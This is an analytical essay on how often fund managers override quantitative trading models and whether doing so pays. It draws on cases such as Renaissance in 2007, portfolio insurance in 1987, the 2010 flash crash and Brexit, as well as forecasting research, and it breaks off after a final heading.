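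Models can also use information that people notice. JPMorgan trained an algorithm on human market commentary and found that its trade recommendations did much better in March than those of algorithms that used market data alone. But new kinds of data can become misleading too, as Coatue found with website traffic.

The case for keeping tested rules depends on how hard it is to get back into the market after selling. Renaissance's institutional fund was down 24% for the year on 20 March (Kishan, *Renaissance Equity Hedge Fund Down 24% This Year on March Slide*), but only 14% at the end of the month. An investor who sold on the 20th would have missed a gain of about 13% in seven trading days. In credit, the Federal Reserve's intervention calmed the market by April, so funds that had been unable to sell may have been lucky.

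An article from CFA Society Netherlands makes the same argument about cheap shares. If its author's firm had reduced its exposure to these shares after their poor results in the late 2010s, it would have missed part of their later recovery.

Stale accounts are a better reason to intervene than losses alone. If an airline's planes are grounded, its last reported profits are a poor guide to its future, whereas a loss on a position may only mean that a good trade has become cheaper. But a manager who stops trusting the accounts still has to decide when to trust them again, and Rosenberg didn't say how he would decide.

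Waiting has its own risks. Cheap shares surged on 9 November, when Pfizer announced the results of its vaccine trial. AQR had tilted some portfolios towards such shares, but its market-neutral fund also held recent winners, which fell. By the end of that day the fund was down 19% for the year. Clients may also refuse to wait. Renaissance's investors asked for at least $5 billion back in the months after 1 December, even though the firm had told them to expect a good strategy to "perform horribly from time to time".

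## How often overrides happen

Nobody outside the firms knows how often people override trading models, and many firms probably couldn't give an exact figure either. There is no public register of overrides. European rules require firms to record material changes to their trading software, but the firms keep those records themselves, and they may have no entry for a manager who sells a quarter of the portfolio without changing the software. The public cases tend to be dramatic, such as the cut at Renaissance in August 2007. Small overrides, such as removing three stocks from an order list, usually stay private because managers have no reason to mention them and few reporters would be interested.

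Firms also disagree about what to count. Fabozzi, Focardi and Jonas (2008), in *Challenges in Quantitative Equity Management*, quoted a manager who distinguished "overlay", which adds human judgement to the model's forecast, from "oversight", which only checks the result against reality. But such a check can lead someone to cancel a trade, and if no rule required the cancellation, it is an override. A firm could therefore report in good faith that it has daily oversight and no overrides.

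### What a rate has to include

A usable override rate requires knowing how many times people intervened, how many decisions the model made, how much capital the interventions affected and how long they lasted. Without all four figures, the same fund can look barely overridden or heavily overridden.

A hypothetical fund that sets positions in 1,000 stocks on each of 250 trading days makes 250,000 position decisions a year. During a ten-day crisis, its managers cut every position by a quarter, and afterwards they return to the model's positions. Counted as one intervention, this is 0.0004% of the year's decisions, and the firm could fairly tell investors that it almost never overrides its model. But the intervention changed 10,000 decisions, or 4% of the year's total. It also overrode the model on every day of the crisis, which would matter to an investor who bought the fund for its behaviour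 in a crisis.

The managers of a second fund of the same size never adjust its overall exposure, but every day they exclude five average-sized positions because of news. The table compares the two funds, ignoring the small changes that exclusions cause in the other 995 positions.

| Measure | Fund with one crisis cut | Fund with daily exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions in the year | 1 | 1,250 |
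| Trading days affected | 4% | 100% |
| Position decisions changed | 4% | 0.5% |
| Gross exposure changed, average for the year | 1% | 0.5% |
| Gross exposure changed, during the crisis | 25% | 0.5% |

The second fund overrides its model far more often than the first by the first two measures, and the first fund does so far more often by the other three. The last row matters most for studying crises, and it is also the figure firms are least likely to publish.

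### What managers say in surveys

Fabozzi and his co-authors came closest to measuring how often overrides happen. In 2007 they surveyed 31 asset managers, 15 in the United States and 16 in Europe, who together managed about $2.2 trillion in equities. Two-thirds had model-driven processes that allowed only 5–10% discretion or oversight.

It is unclear what the respondents' percentages are percentages of. One head of quantitative equity said that decisions were "95 percent model driven" and that the team looked through the trader's list and pulled a trade if necessary. If taken literally, 5% of 1,000 daily orders would be 50 cancelled or altered trades a day, which seems a lot for what the manager called a "sanity check". Most respondents probably chose a small number to convey that people changed a little.

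The typical reasons for stepping in were also minor. Managers wanted to be sure that the numbers made sense and that the model wasn't buying stock in a company affected by news or rumours missing from its data. They checked large positions more closely. Some firms had automated part of this work with software that scanned the news and flagged affected companies.

One manager told Fabozzi and colleagues that portfolio managers talk more to traders in extreme markets. Another said their firm never overrode the model's forecasts but allowed itself "a small degree of freedom" on risk. Managers use that freedom to cut gross exposure when markets fall sharply, so a firm in the group with 5–10% discretion in an ordinary year could still halve its positions in a bad week.

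The textbook *Quantitative Equity Investing* reports two earlier surveys by the same team. The first, based on interviews with 61 managers at European firms in 2003, found that fully automated management was still rare. In the second, in 2006, 21 of 38 firms in North America and Europe ran at least part of their equities automatically. The samples differ, so automation may have grown less than these figures suggest, and some of the 21 firms may have automated only a very small part. Firms that automate may also keep the power to intervene. Only 4 of 36 firms in the 2006 survey used models designed to recognise a change of market regime, such as a shift from calm to turmoil. Most relied on human judgement for that, so people had to decide whether a crisis had made the model's past data irrelevant.

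Attitudes to discretion seem to have relaxed over the next few years, although the surveys asked different questions. In the 2007 survey, 68% disagreed that the most effective process combines quantitative tools with a fundamental overlay, meaning adjustments based on analysts' views of companies. When the Japanese bank Nomura (2010) asked quantitative managers whether a discretionary overlay belonged in the process, 79% said yes. A manager could give both answers by believing that models usually do better alone but still wanting the right to step in. Nomura's sample was also small, as its published percentages are consistent with about 28 respondents.

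A larger poll at a London conference, published in Nomura's *Survey results* (2012), asked where discretion belonged:

| Place of a discretionary overlay | Answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Only when developing a new model or process | 14 |
| Adding or removing individual securities | 18 |
| Changing views on factors | 6 |
| Anywhere in the process | 48 |

In 72 of the 90 answers (80%), respondents accepted human judgement in the running of a live model, leaving out those who would use discretion only in development. Of 88 respondents, 66 reported no change in the amount of discretion they used over the past year, 17 reported an increase and 5 a reduction. The "no change" group included firms that allowed no discretion at all.

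The respondents' rebalancing habits show how hard it would be to calculate an override rate from such answers. Of the 87 who answered, 58 rebalanced their portfolios at flexible times, and some of them took events such as economic announcements into account. Waiting until after an announcement is an override if the manager does it because of a bad feeling about the day, but not if the manager is following a written calendar.

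All these surveys measure whether managers are allowed to use discretion or what they think of it, not how often they use it. A manager who thinks discretion has a place "anywhere" may not have used it for years, and one who rejects it in principle may still have cut positions in August 2007. The respondents were also often responsible for the models, so they had reason to present their process as disciplined.

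### Renaissance's own estimate

In a 2023 interview with Goldman Sachs, Renaissance CEO Peter Brown said that the firm does not impose its own judgement on the markets or interfere with its trading systems. He added that the firm does cut back when something is happening in the world and it thinks the model underestimates the risk, but "those occasions are pretty rare". *Notes from RenTec CEO Peter Brown on the GS Podcast*, by Kris, a blogger with a background in trading, reproduces his remarks.

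The exception Brown described covers only cuts, not extra positions taken on a hunch. This is consistent with the surveyed manager who allowed some freedom on risk but none on forecasts.

"Pretty rare" is vague. Brown was in his 30th year at the firm, or roughly 7,500 trading days. If Renaissance had cut back ten times for ten days each, people would have overridden the model on 100 of those days, or 1.3%. Three such cuts would make it 0.4%. Most people would call either figure rare, but an investor could reasonably disagree if the ten cuts came in the ten worst markets of the period, because the firm would then have overridden its model in every serious crisis.

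Even the episodes Brown chose to discuss don't give a firm count. Renaissance clearly cut its positions in August 2007. When its technology shares fell in March 2000, Brown at first left the computer alone, and he said only that Renaissance "eventually" got through the losses. In the autumn of 2008, two senior executives from a firm that held Renaissance's margin money asked for a meeting to offer reassurance. Simons concluded that they wouldn't have come unless their firm was in real trouble, and Renaissance withdrew its money shortly before that firm disappeared. This use of human judgement may have mattered more than many trading decisions, but it was probably not an override, because moving collateral to a safer place does not in itself change the positions the model prescribes.

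### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

A more direct measure would compare the trades a rule prescribed with the trades people made. The crash of 19 October 1987 almost allows this comparison because many large investors were using versions of one rule, portfolio insurance. The rule is to sell stock index futures, or the shares themselves, as the market falls and buy them back as it rises, which imitates an option that limits the investor's losses.

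A handful of managers ran most of these portfolio insurance programmes. Fortune's *The Great Crash* (1987) put the insured assets at perhaps $60 billion, up from about $15 billion two years earlier. A member of the presidential task force that investigated the crash later estimated $60 billion to $90 billion in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*.

Portfolio insurance is a risk rule, so the override to look for is a decision to sell less than it prescribed. The prescribed selling was not an override, however much damage it did.

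The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission, estimated that three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares on 19 October 1987, when the American market fell by about 20%. Portfolio insurers also sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, for a total of roughly $6 billion.

How much they should have sold depends on how steep the rules were, which varied with the loss each client was willing to bear. The following figures are therefore only illustrations, based on $60 billion of insured assets:

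| Share of portfolio sold for each 1% fall | Sales prescribed by a 20% fall | Portion carried out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $6 billion | All |
| 1% | $12 billion | Half |
| 2% | $24 billion | A quarter |

If the insured assets were $90 billion, the most demanding of these rules would have required $36 billion of sales, and the insurers would have made only a sixth of those sales.

Much of that shortfall could reflect a lack of buyers rather than overrides. Total sales on the New York Stock Exchange that day came to just under $21 billion, so the market could hardly have absorbed another $18 billion, even with the futures market taking much of it. Insurers that could have sold but waited for a better price were overriding their models, unless their rules allowed the delay, but the totals don't distinguish them from insurers that tried to sell and found no buyers.

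Wells Fargo Investment Advisors may have overridden its programme while selling shares for General Motors. It was selling from the company's $33 billion portfolio in blocks of 2 million shares, and Financial History (2018) counts thirteen such transactions, worth almost $1.1 billion. Orders reached the exchange every hour until 2 p.m., when they stopped. The magazine gives no reason. The programme may have sold everything its rule required, in which case nobody overrode it. If someone at Wells Fargo stopped the selling early, that was an override, and its size depends on how many blocks were left to sell.

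### Automatic halts in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within minutes. A large investor had begun selling stock index futures through an algorithm programmed to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated for several months, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) presents their findings.

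The trade magazine FOW's summary of the regulators' findings, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, reports that some firms' automated systems shut themselves down, leaving their traders to decide what to do.

The automatic shutdown was a risk rule and should not count towards a rate of overriding, but the decision that followed might. Suppose a firm's rules impose a five-minute pause after an extreme price move and then allow trading to resume. A trader who keeps the system off for twenty minutes has overridden it for the last fifteen. If the rules instead require a person to approve the restart, that person decides how long the pause lasts, but any time beyond the five minutes is still an override if the model would have traded.

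Traders had good reasons to wait. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000, because orders were filled at quotes that market makers never expected anyone to accept. Exchanges and the industry's regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from their 2.40 p.m. levels. A trader who had bought one share and sold another as a hedge might have learned that evening that only one trade still stood.

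FOW does not report how many firms paused or for how long. Many of them were probably market makers and short-term trading firms, so even an exact count would be weak evidence of how often hedge funds override their models. A count of "systems switched off" would also mix automatic halts with human decisions, so treating it as a count of overrides would greatly overstate how often people intervened.

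### The Brexit vote

The British referendum of 23 June 2016 on leaving the European Union was unusual because everyone knew the date of the possible shock in advance, so managers could decide calmly whether to override their models.

Fortune's *Computer-Driven Hedge Funds Beat Human Managers on Brexit Night* (2016), a Reuters report, said that some managers had reduced the positions of their machine strategies before the vote to protect themselves from large market swings. It didn't name those managers, but it did name Buford Scott of Stelrox Capital, who let his currency models run without interference and earned 1.5%.

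Other accounts suggest that intervention was the exception. Taub (2016), in *How Ready Were Hedge Funds for the Brexit Rout?*, reported that some funds had reduced their exposure in the weeks before the Brexit vote but that quants had not. Furelid (2016) quoted the asset manager Lyxor on commodity trading advisers (CTAs), most of which follow trends in futures markets. In the final week, markets shifted towards a vote to remain, but Lyxor said that CTAs "held on to their long Brexit positions". These reports can all be right if a minority of managers cut positions by hand while the group as a whole did not. None of them gives a number, so the minority could be 2% or 30%.

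Fund returns can't show how often managers override their models. Financial Advisor's *Machines Lead Hedge Fund Traders in Brexit Chaos* (2016) reported gains on the day after the vote of 5.1% for a fund at Lynx Asset Management, 4.2% for one at Capital Fund Management and 1.35% for Systematica's main fund. If a fund on course to gain 5% had halved its positions, it would have gained 2.5%, well inside that range. Different models could also produce the same spread without any overrides. Within Man Group, four computer-driven programmes returned between −0.7% and +1.3%.

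Some of the reported cuts may also have followed existing risk rules, because the date was known in advance. A firm could have had a policy, written years earlier, of halving its positions before every major referendum, and reporters asking in July could easily have counted such a cut as an intervention.

### Rule-driven selling in 2025 and 2026

More recent market swings have led to a lot of automatic selling, which is easy to mistake for human intervention. In November 2026, when the Nasdaq 100 index of mainly technology shares was moving by 3% to 6% a day, Hedgeweek reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that CTAs would sell about $68 billion of equities over the next five trading days. The funds were betting against the main American indices, and their models had not yet classified the recent recovery as a lasting change of trend. This selling, like the volatility-control funds' sales that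 autumn, does not count as an override.

Goldman's figure could be used to measure overrides from outside. To forecast such sales, a bank has to assume that the funds will follow their rules. If the market then moved as the bank expected and the funds sold only $40 billion, the missing $28 billion would be an upper limit on how much selling managers had held back. The limit would be very rough, because the bank doesn't know the funds' exact models, and a wrong guess about them would look like an override.

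Losses can also lead to routine model revisions, which shouldn't be counted as overrides. Mannix (2025) reported in *Trend followers search for answers after a year to forget* that quants had new ideas for making their strategies less vulnerable to sudden reversals.

### From almost never to most of a crisis

The evidence suggests that small, everyday changes affect between nearly zero and perhaps 5–10% of decisions. The upper figure relies on what managers reported in a 2007 survey, and the true figure for most of them was probably lower. That survey figure also excludes the third of respondents whose processes left more room for judgement.

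Cuts to a whole portfolio are much less frequent. Renaissance's history is better documented than most firms', and public accounts describe two clear cases: Simons's decision to stop trading in 1989 and the cuts of August 2007. That is one every 17 years over the 34 years before Brown's interview. If Brown's "few occasions" were as many as ten in his three decades there, the rate would be one every three years. Other firms' rates may differ widely from both figures.

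The share of funds that override their models in any one crisis is unknown. Some did before the Brexit vote and some did in 2020, but nobody has published a count of the funds that could have intervened and chose not to. Overrides range from excluding a few shares to taking the whole portfolio out of the market, as Coatue did with its quant fund. If portfolio insurers in 1987 were following rules that called for heavy selling as prices fell, and held back by choice, they overrode at least half of the selling those rules required on the worst day of the crash.

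## Whether overrides help

An override helps if the fund ends up with more money than it would have had with the model left alone. Outsiders can rarely observe that counterfactual result. A fund's reported profit or loss after it cuts positions doesn't show whether the cut helped, because without it the fund might have made a larger profit or suffered a much larger loss.

### What an override has to predict

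Suppose a manager cuts a fraction *c* of every position. The model's full portfolio then earns a return *r*, as a share of the fund's capital, until the manager restores the positions. The override's gain, also as a share of capital, is

−c × r − k

where *k* is the cost of closing the positions and reopening them.

The fund in the earlier example has $100 million of capital and $800 million of gross exposure. Cutting a quarter of its positions takes $200 million of trades, and restoring them takes another $200 million. If trading costs 0.25% of the value traded, five times the spread cost assumed for a calm day, the fund pays $0.5 million to cut the positions and the same amount to restore them.

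| Full portfolio's result before re-entry | Saved or given up | Trading costs | Value of the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses $8 million | +$2 million | −$1 million | +$1 million |
| Gains $8 million | −$2 million | −$1 million | −$3 million |
| Loses $8 million, then gains $10 million | −$0.5 million | −$1 million | −$1.5 million |

In the last row, the manager correctly foresaw a loss but still cost the fund money by buying back too late. Buying back at the bottom would have left the fund $1 million ahead, so the delay cost $2.5 million.

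Because of trading costs, a manager also loses more from a wrong decision to cut than they gain from a right one. If the full portfolio will either gain or lose $8 million, the manager has to be right three times out of four to break even. For cutting to pay off, the full portfolio would have to lose more than $4 million on average after the decision. A larger cut doesn't lower that threshold, because it increases the costs at least as much as the savings. In practice it probably raises the threshold, since trading costs grow faster than the size of the order.

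The fund holds its positions because its model forecasts that they will make money. Anyone who cuts them to improve returns is therefore claiming that the forecast is wrong by more than the cost of trading. A trigger such as news, a past loss or a bad feeling justifies the cut only if it predicts further losses.

A large fund may also overestimate how much cutting its positions helped. Suppose the trades it makes to cut them move prices by 0.5% against the $600 million of positions it kept, which costs it $3 million. Those price moves also make the full portfolio's return look worse, so the manager seems to have predicted a loss that the cut helped to cause.

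### Knowledge the model lacks

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the best case for overruling a formula in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In his example, a formula based on facts such as age and academic field gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. A sensible person who learned that the professor had just broken a leg would overrule the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data.

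During the crash of 6 May 2010, Renaissance faced something close to a "broken leg" case, in which people know a decisive fact that is missing from the model. Peter Brown told Goldman Sachs that the firm saw trades at absurd prices and long delays in its price feeds, so it briefly stopped trading. The model was receiving outdated prices. Staff could check this without forecasting the market, and they could tell when the problem ended. Brown didn't say how much money the pause saved or cost.

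A large loss alone doesn't give people information the model lacks, because the model already has the prices that caused it. Cutting the whole portfolio also requires knowledge that applies to nearly every position, whereas most news concerns a few companies. In August 2007 Brown and Jim Simons had such knowledge, since both believed that other funds were dumping similar positions. But they couldn't tell from this when the selling would end, and they drew opposite conclusions from it.

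Managers often defend an override by arguing that the crisis is unlike any other. In the 1940s, the psychologist Gordon Allport similarly argued that even if 80% of a group of young offenders commit another crime, it doesn't follow that a particular member has an 80% chance of doing so. The argument has some force when an event has no precedent in the model's data, as with the closures of March 2020, but the manager may have no relevant experience either.

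People rarely predict better than formulas do. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl counted 136 studies from many fields and found that no more than 5% favoured human judgement. In one of the earliest, psychiatrists were slightly better than a simple tally of 21 favourable factors at predicting which prisoners would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting which would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

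These studies mostly compare a person's own prediction with a formula's. They are strong evidence against second-guessing a model every day, but weaker evidence against following it almost always and overriding it only when a rare, decisive fact is missing from the model. However, a frightened manager can easily mistake an ordinary setback for such an exception.

### Cutting after losses

Many overrides in a crisis respond to losses, so their value depends on whether losses tend to continue. Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, worked this out for rules that sell a whole portfolio after it has lost a set amount over a set period. The money then sits in cash until the strategy has a good enough result in a single period. Such a rule is a risk rule and not an override, but the arithmetic is the same for a person who sells after losses. The rule changes the average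 return by

p × (cash return − the strategy's average return while the investor is out)

where *p* is the share of the time spent out of the strategy. This is the test above for a cut of 100%, averaged over many cuts, with interest on the cash included and trading costs left out.

If each period's return is independent of the one before, a loss does not help predict later returns. An investor who leaves the strategy after a loss therefore only misses its usual profit. If the strategy normally beats cash by 10 percentage points a year, being out of it 5% of the time gives up an average of half a percentage point a year.

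The result can be different if returns trend, meaning that losses tend to follow losses. Kaminski and Lo found that a stop-loss rule with reasonable settings raises the average return if the correlation between one period's return and the next is at least as high as the strategy's Sharpe ratio. That ratio is the average return above cash divided by volatility, measured over the same length of period. A better strategy therefore needs a stronger trend to meet this condition. A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 has a monthly ratio of about 0.29, so its monthly returns would need a correlation of at least 0.29, which is high. A strategy with an annual ratio of 2 would need a correlation of at least 0.58.

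When returns tend to reverse, selling after losses does harm because the investor misses the recovery. Losses can also continue and then reverse within a single crisis. In August 2007 the simulated losses continued for three days and reversed on the fourth, so only the earliest exit beat holding.

Managers sometimes give a different reason for selling, which is that the market has changed from a normal state to a bad one. Here the important number is the manager's accuracy, the share of the time out of the market that really does fall in the bad state. Kaminski and Lo's formula for the minimum accuracy is

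(normal return − cash return) / (normal return − bad-state return)

If a strategy earns 1% a month in normal times and loses 3% a month in bad ones, and cash earns 0.2%, the minimum accuracy is 20%. If it loses only 0.6% a month in bad times, the minimum is 50%. If it beats cash even in bad times, no level of accuracy is enough. Kaminski and Lo suggest that pessimism may help explain why stop-loss rules are so popular, since an investor who expects terrible losses in bad times will accept an inaccurate rule. Similarly, a frightened manager who expects to lose 3% a month, when the true figure is 0.6%, will settle for 20% accuracy when at least 50% is needed.

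Kaminski and Lo also tested stop-loss rules on daily prices of American stock index futures from January 1993 to November 2011, moving the money into Treasury note futures after each exit. Rules that reacted within days lowered returns across a wide range of settings. Rules that reacted over a month or longer did better, and one monthly version raised the return by 1.5% and lowered volatility by 5%. This is discouraging for crisis overrides, which usually have to happen within days, but the results may not carry over to a market-neutral fund. Some of the benefit also probably came from owning government bonds while shares were falling.

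Stop-losses have sometimes done well on individual shares. Yufeng Han and colleagues tested them on momentum, the strategy of buying recent winners and selling short recent losers (summarised by LeCompte in *Stop-losses to Avoid Stock Momentum Crashes?*). From 1926 to 2013 the strategy earned 1.93% a month with a 15% stop-loss and 0.99% without one. But the test required complicated orders and weighted all shares equally, however small the company, so a large fund could hardly have earned that much. Results for American shares were less favourable in Dai (2021), where stop-loss rules earned less on average than an optimised benchmark, although they reduced risk, especially in falling markets.

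If a manager can describe a danger in measurable terms, a rule may be able to deal with it. Daniel and Moskowitz (2014) found in *Momentum Crashes* that the worst losses of momentum strategies were partly predictable. They came when the market rebounded after falling and becoming volatile. A version of the strategy that adjusted its positions to forecasts of return and risk had about twice the Sharpe ratio of the ordinary one. In *Stop the Losses*, the investment firm Research Affiliates describes using stop-losses on whole quantitative strategies as well as on single instruments.

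A written rule can also help by setting the conditions for returning to the strategy. Kaminski and Lo included such a condition partly because of what they call the "snake-bite" effect, in which people who have lost money on a strategy are reluctant to go back to it. A manager who cuts exposure by instinct usually has no such condition, which probably explains the late re-entry in the table above.

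### A cut that costs money and saves the fund

A manager may have good reason to cut positions even when the test predicts a loss, because the test measures only average returns, and a fund that runs out of money can't hold its positions until they recover. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explained this problem a year before LTCM's collapse. A price gap that is certain to close eventually can widen first, as in LTCM's convergence trades, and the trader must then put up more money immediately.

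A trader with enough money covers the losses and waits. Most professional traders, however, manage money for investors who may not understand the trade and see only a loss. These investors may reasonably conclude that the trader is less skilled than they had thought and take their money out, just when the trade has become more attractive. Lenders often withdraw even sooner. Shleifer and Vishny add that some traders will sell before they have to, for fear of larger withdrawals later, and that a boss who is unsure of a subordinate may close a losing position before anyone knows whether it was a good one.

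Borrowing makes the choice starker. Suppose that over the next week, the fund with $100 million of capital and $800 million of gross exposure has a 90% chance of gaining 4% of gross exposure, or $32 million, and a 10% chance of losing 6%, or $48 million. After that loss, its lenders would seize the portfolio, and the fire sale would destroy the remaining capital. Cutting every position by half beforehand would cost $2 million in trading and halve both the gain and the loss, and the lenders would not seize the portfolio.

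| Decision | Capital after a good week | Capital after a bad week | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | $132 million | Nothing | $118.8 million |
| Cut by half | $114 million | $74 million | $110 million |

The cut lowers the average result by $8.8 million, so it fails the test. But a fund that holds its positions through ten such weeks has only about a 35% chance of surviving all of them.

Whether the cut is worthwhile depends on whose money is at stake. An investor whose wealth is split equally among twenty such funds might prefer that they all hold their positions, provided they don't all fail in the same week. Crowding makes simultaneous failure more likely. A founder with a fortune in one firm would probably choose the cut. Greg Zuckerman, who wrote a book on Simons, told Bloomberg Radio that Renaissance could borrow ten times its capital or more when it liked the opportunities, and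 that its banks could get nervous. If so, Simons had to consider how his lenders might react as well as how prices would move.

Caution costs traders least before losses begin. Shleifer and Vishny show this with a numerical example in which an asset is worth 1.00 but nervous investors have pushed its price down. If professional traders put all their money into the asset, its price starts at 0.90. If investors then grow more nervous, the price falls to 0.76, clients leave, and the traders have to sell some of the asset at that low price. If the traders instead keep about 13% of their money in cash, the price starts lower, at 0.87. But when investors grow more nervous, the traders have about 8% more money than in the first case and can buy instead of selling. With these numbers, keeping cash is more profitable only if the chance of investors growing more nervous is above 35%.

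The same override can therefore be right for one fund and wrong for another with identical positions, depending on how stable their funding is. Hombert and Thesmar's model in *Limits of Limits of Arbitrage* predicts that traders with stable funding recover more strongly after poor results. Such a fund gives up more by cutting its positions after a loss and risks less by keeping them. The banks that took over LTCM had stable funding, and they made money on the positions that had ruined its partners.

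### The warning Renaissance dismissed in 2000

Refusing to override a model can also lose money. In early 2000, Renaissance's Medallion fund held large positions in internet companies, and Brown dismissed a warning about them from the head of risk control. In *Are Renaissance Technologies just trend followers* (2019), an investor posting on a forum as RuleNumberOne quoted Zuckerman's account of what followed. Medallion had gained 10.5% in January and had made more than $700 million by March. After technology shares peaked on 10 March, it lost about $90 million in one day and $80 million the next, and its losses approached $300 million in total.

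Researchers worked through several nights before they had a theory of what had gone wrong. One of the system's signals bought shares that had risen in the previous weeks, expecting them to keep rising. It had worked for years, but it was now generating recommendations to buy more shares as the market fell. Acting on the warning would have been far easier than repairing the portfolio, which nobody could rebuild quickly because Medallion traded about 8,000 stocks.

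If the internet shares caused the whole loss, halving those positions in time would have saved up to $150 million, less trading costs. But Brown didn't say when the warning came. If the shares had gained $300 million between the warning and the peak, halving the positions at the warning would have saved nothing overall. Many people had worried about technology shares during their two-year surge, and a fund that acted on that worry at the start would have missed most of the rise.

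Brown also remarked to Goldman Sachs that the head of risk control always wants to cut back, because his job is to prevent losses. A warning that comes every time doesn't help anyone tell a dangerous month from an ordinary one, which may explain why Brown ignored it. But he later blamed himself for not appreciating the risk. That criticism is more useful than saying he should have foreseen the crash, because if the positions were riskier than the firm intended, it had a reason to reduce them even without an opinion on when the shares would fall.

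Brunnermeier and Nagel found in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* that hedge funds held many technology shares as prices rose and avoided much of the fall by cutting their holdings of shares that were about to drop. Their study covers hedge funds in general, so it shows that good timing was possible, but not that people who overrule models are good at it. A rule like Daniel and Moskowitz's might not have helped Medallion either, since they found that momentum crashes follow market declines and this crash came at a peak.

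Medallion still gained 98.5% in 2000 despite the mistake, according to Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market*. Switching off the whole system in March for the rest of the year would therefore have been a much worse error than ignoring the warning, but switching off one signal might have been an excellent decision.

### Experiments and field studies

Fund managers seldom reveal what the formula recommended, what the person decided and how each turned out, but researchers outside finance have been able to observe all three. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people made forecasts, such as how well business students would do based on their applications. Some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts and saw how far off it was. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts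 or on a person's, usually their own.

Participants who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform them. Avoiding the model was a mistake, because people's errors on the student task were 15% to 29% larger than the model's. Participants seem to have forgiven human mistakes more easily than the model's.

In a market crisis, everyone at the firm sees the trading model make errors for several days in a row. The experiments therefore suggest that the urge to override will be strongest after a loss, whether or not the model has stopped working. Even experienced investors may feel it. Zuckerman told Bloomberg Radio that Simons, as shares were tumbling in late 2018, phoned the manager of his personal fortune to ask whether he should buy protection. But the model in the experiments stayed equally good throughout, while a trading model may get worse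 in a crisis. The experiments therefore show a bias towards overriding too often, but they can't show that any particular override is a mistake.

Evidence from companies is more favourable to human judgement. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 product demand forecasts from four companies where planners could adjust the computer's figure. The adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often did harm. Planners also did better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it, apparently because they were too optimistic.

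A likely reason is that planners made large changes when they knew something specific, such as a coming sales promotion, and small ones when they just wanted to tinker. This fits the broken-leg case, and it would favour a fund that intervenes rarely and for a stated reason over one that trims its positions whenever the market looks bad. The finding about direction also seems to favour cutting positions over adding to them, but the comparison is loose because selling shares lowers their price, while lowering a sales forecast for shampoo doesn't make people buy less of it.

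Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test sorted applicants into three groups by promise, and managers were free to overrule its recommendations. Introducing the test increased the time new workers stayed in the job by about 15%. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions to its recommendations hired workers who left sooner. If managers had been acting on useful information the test missed, their results should have been better, so many of the exceptions were probably mistakes or favouritism.

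A few people may be good at overriding a model even when most are not. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined American judges who could depart from an algorithm's advice on whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. Ideally, a fund would give the power to override only to people like that minority, but they are hard to identify. Judges and hiring managers make hundreds of similar decisions, whereas a fund manager may face three real crises in a career, which is too few to judge skill reliably.

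None of these settings has lenders, crowding or a risk of ruin, but the way people decide probably does carry over. They lose faith in a formula after visible errors, they make too many exceptions, and they do best when they have definite information that the formula lacks. A crisis makes the first two tendencies worse and only sometimes gives people that information.

### Why fund averages do not settle it

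Harvey, Rattray and colleagues compared systematic funds with discretionary ones from 1996 to 2014 and found similar performance after adjusting for risk. This is a good reason not to avoid systematic funds, but it provides little evidence on whether overrides help.

Comparing the returns of systematic and discretionary funds does not show whether overrides help, because the systematic funds' returns already include the effects of any overrides. Suppose discretionary funds earn 10% a year. Systematic funds would match them whether overrides raised their models' returns from 8% to 10% or lowered them from 12% to 10%. The two groups also trade different things with different amounts of borrowing, and a discretionary manager who chooses shares all year is doing a different job from someone who halves a model's positions on one bad afternoon.

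Judging whether an override helped requires a shadow portfolio, a record of what the model would have held and earned without interference. Firms can produce one, and Two Sigma must have done something similar to work out that unauthorised changes had cost some clients $165 million. No such record is public for famous overrides, and even the basic facts may be in dispute. Brown recalled that Renaissance was already cutting positions when prices recovered in August 2007. The Reformed Broker's *The Billion-Dollar Lesson* (2016) reproduces an account in which Renaissance's Medallion fund had lost almost $1 billion, about a fifth of its value, and executives were only on the verge of selling, which would mean there was hardly an override to evaluate.

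Crisis overrides would be too rare to judge by their results even if firms kept perfect records. In the first example above, a manager who is right three-quarters of the time only breaks even. By a standard statistical calculation, it would take about 23 overrides to reliably distinguish that manager from one who is guessing. At one override every three years, that is roughly 70 years. A fund that excludes five shares a day could evaluate its exclusions within months, but those decisions matter less than crisis overrides.

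## What overrides show about the autonomy of trading models

How independent a trading model is depends on whether it trades without anyone's approval, whether people have the right to stop it, and whether they can do so in time and at a cost the fund can bear. Knowing that people sometimes overrule the model doesn't settle this. A firm can truthfully tell investors that people oversee its models even if nobody there approves any of their trades, and a manager with every right to sell may find no buyers.

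A successful override shows that people had the right to intervene and could do so in time on that occasion. A long record without overrides shows much less, because it may mean that nobody needed to step in or that nobody was watching.

### Stopping the model and selling its positions

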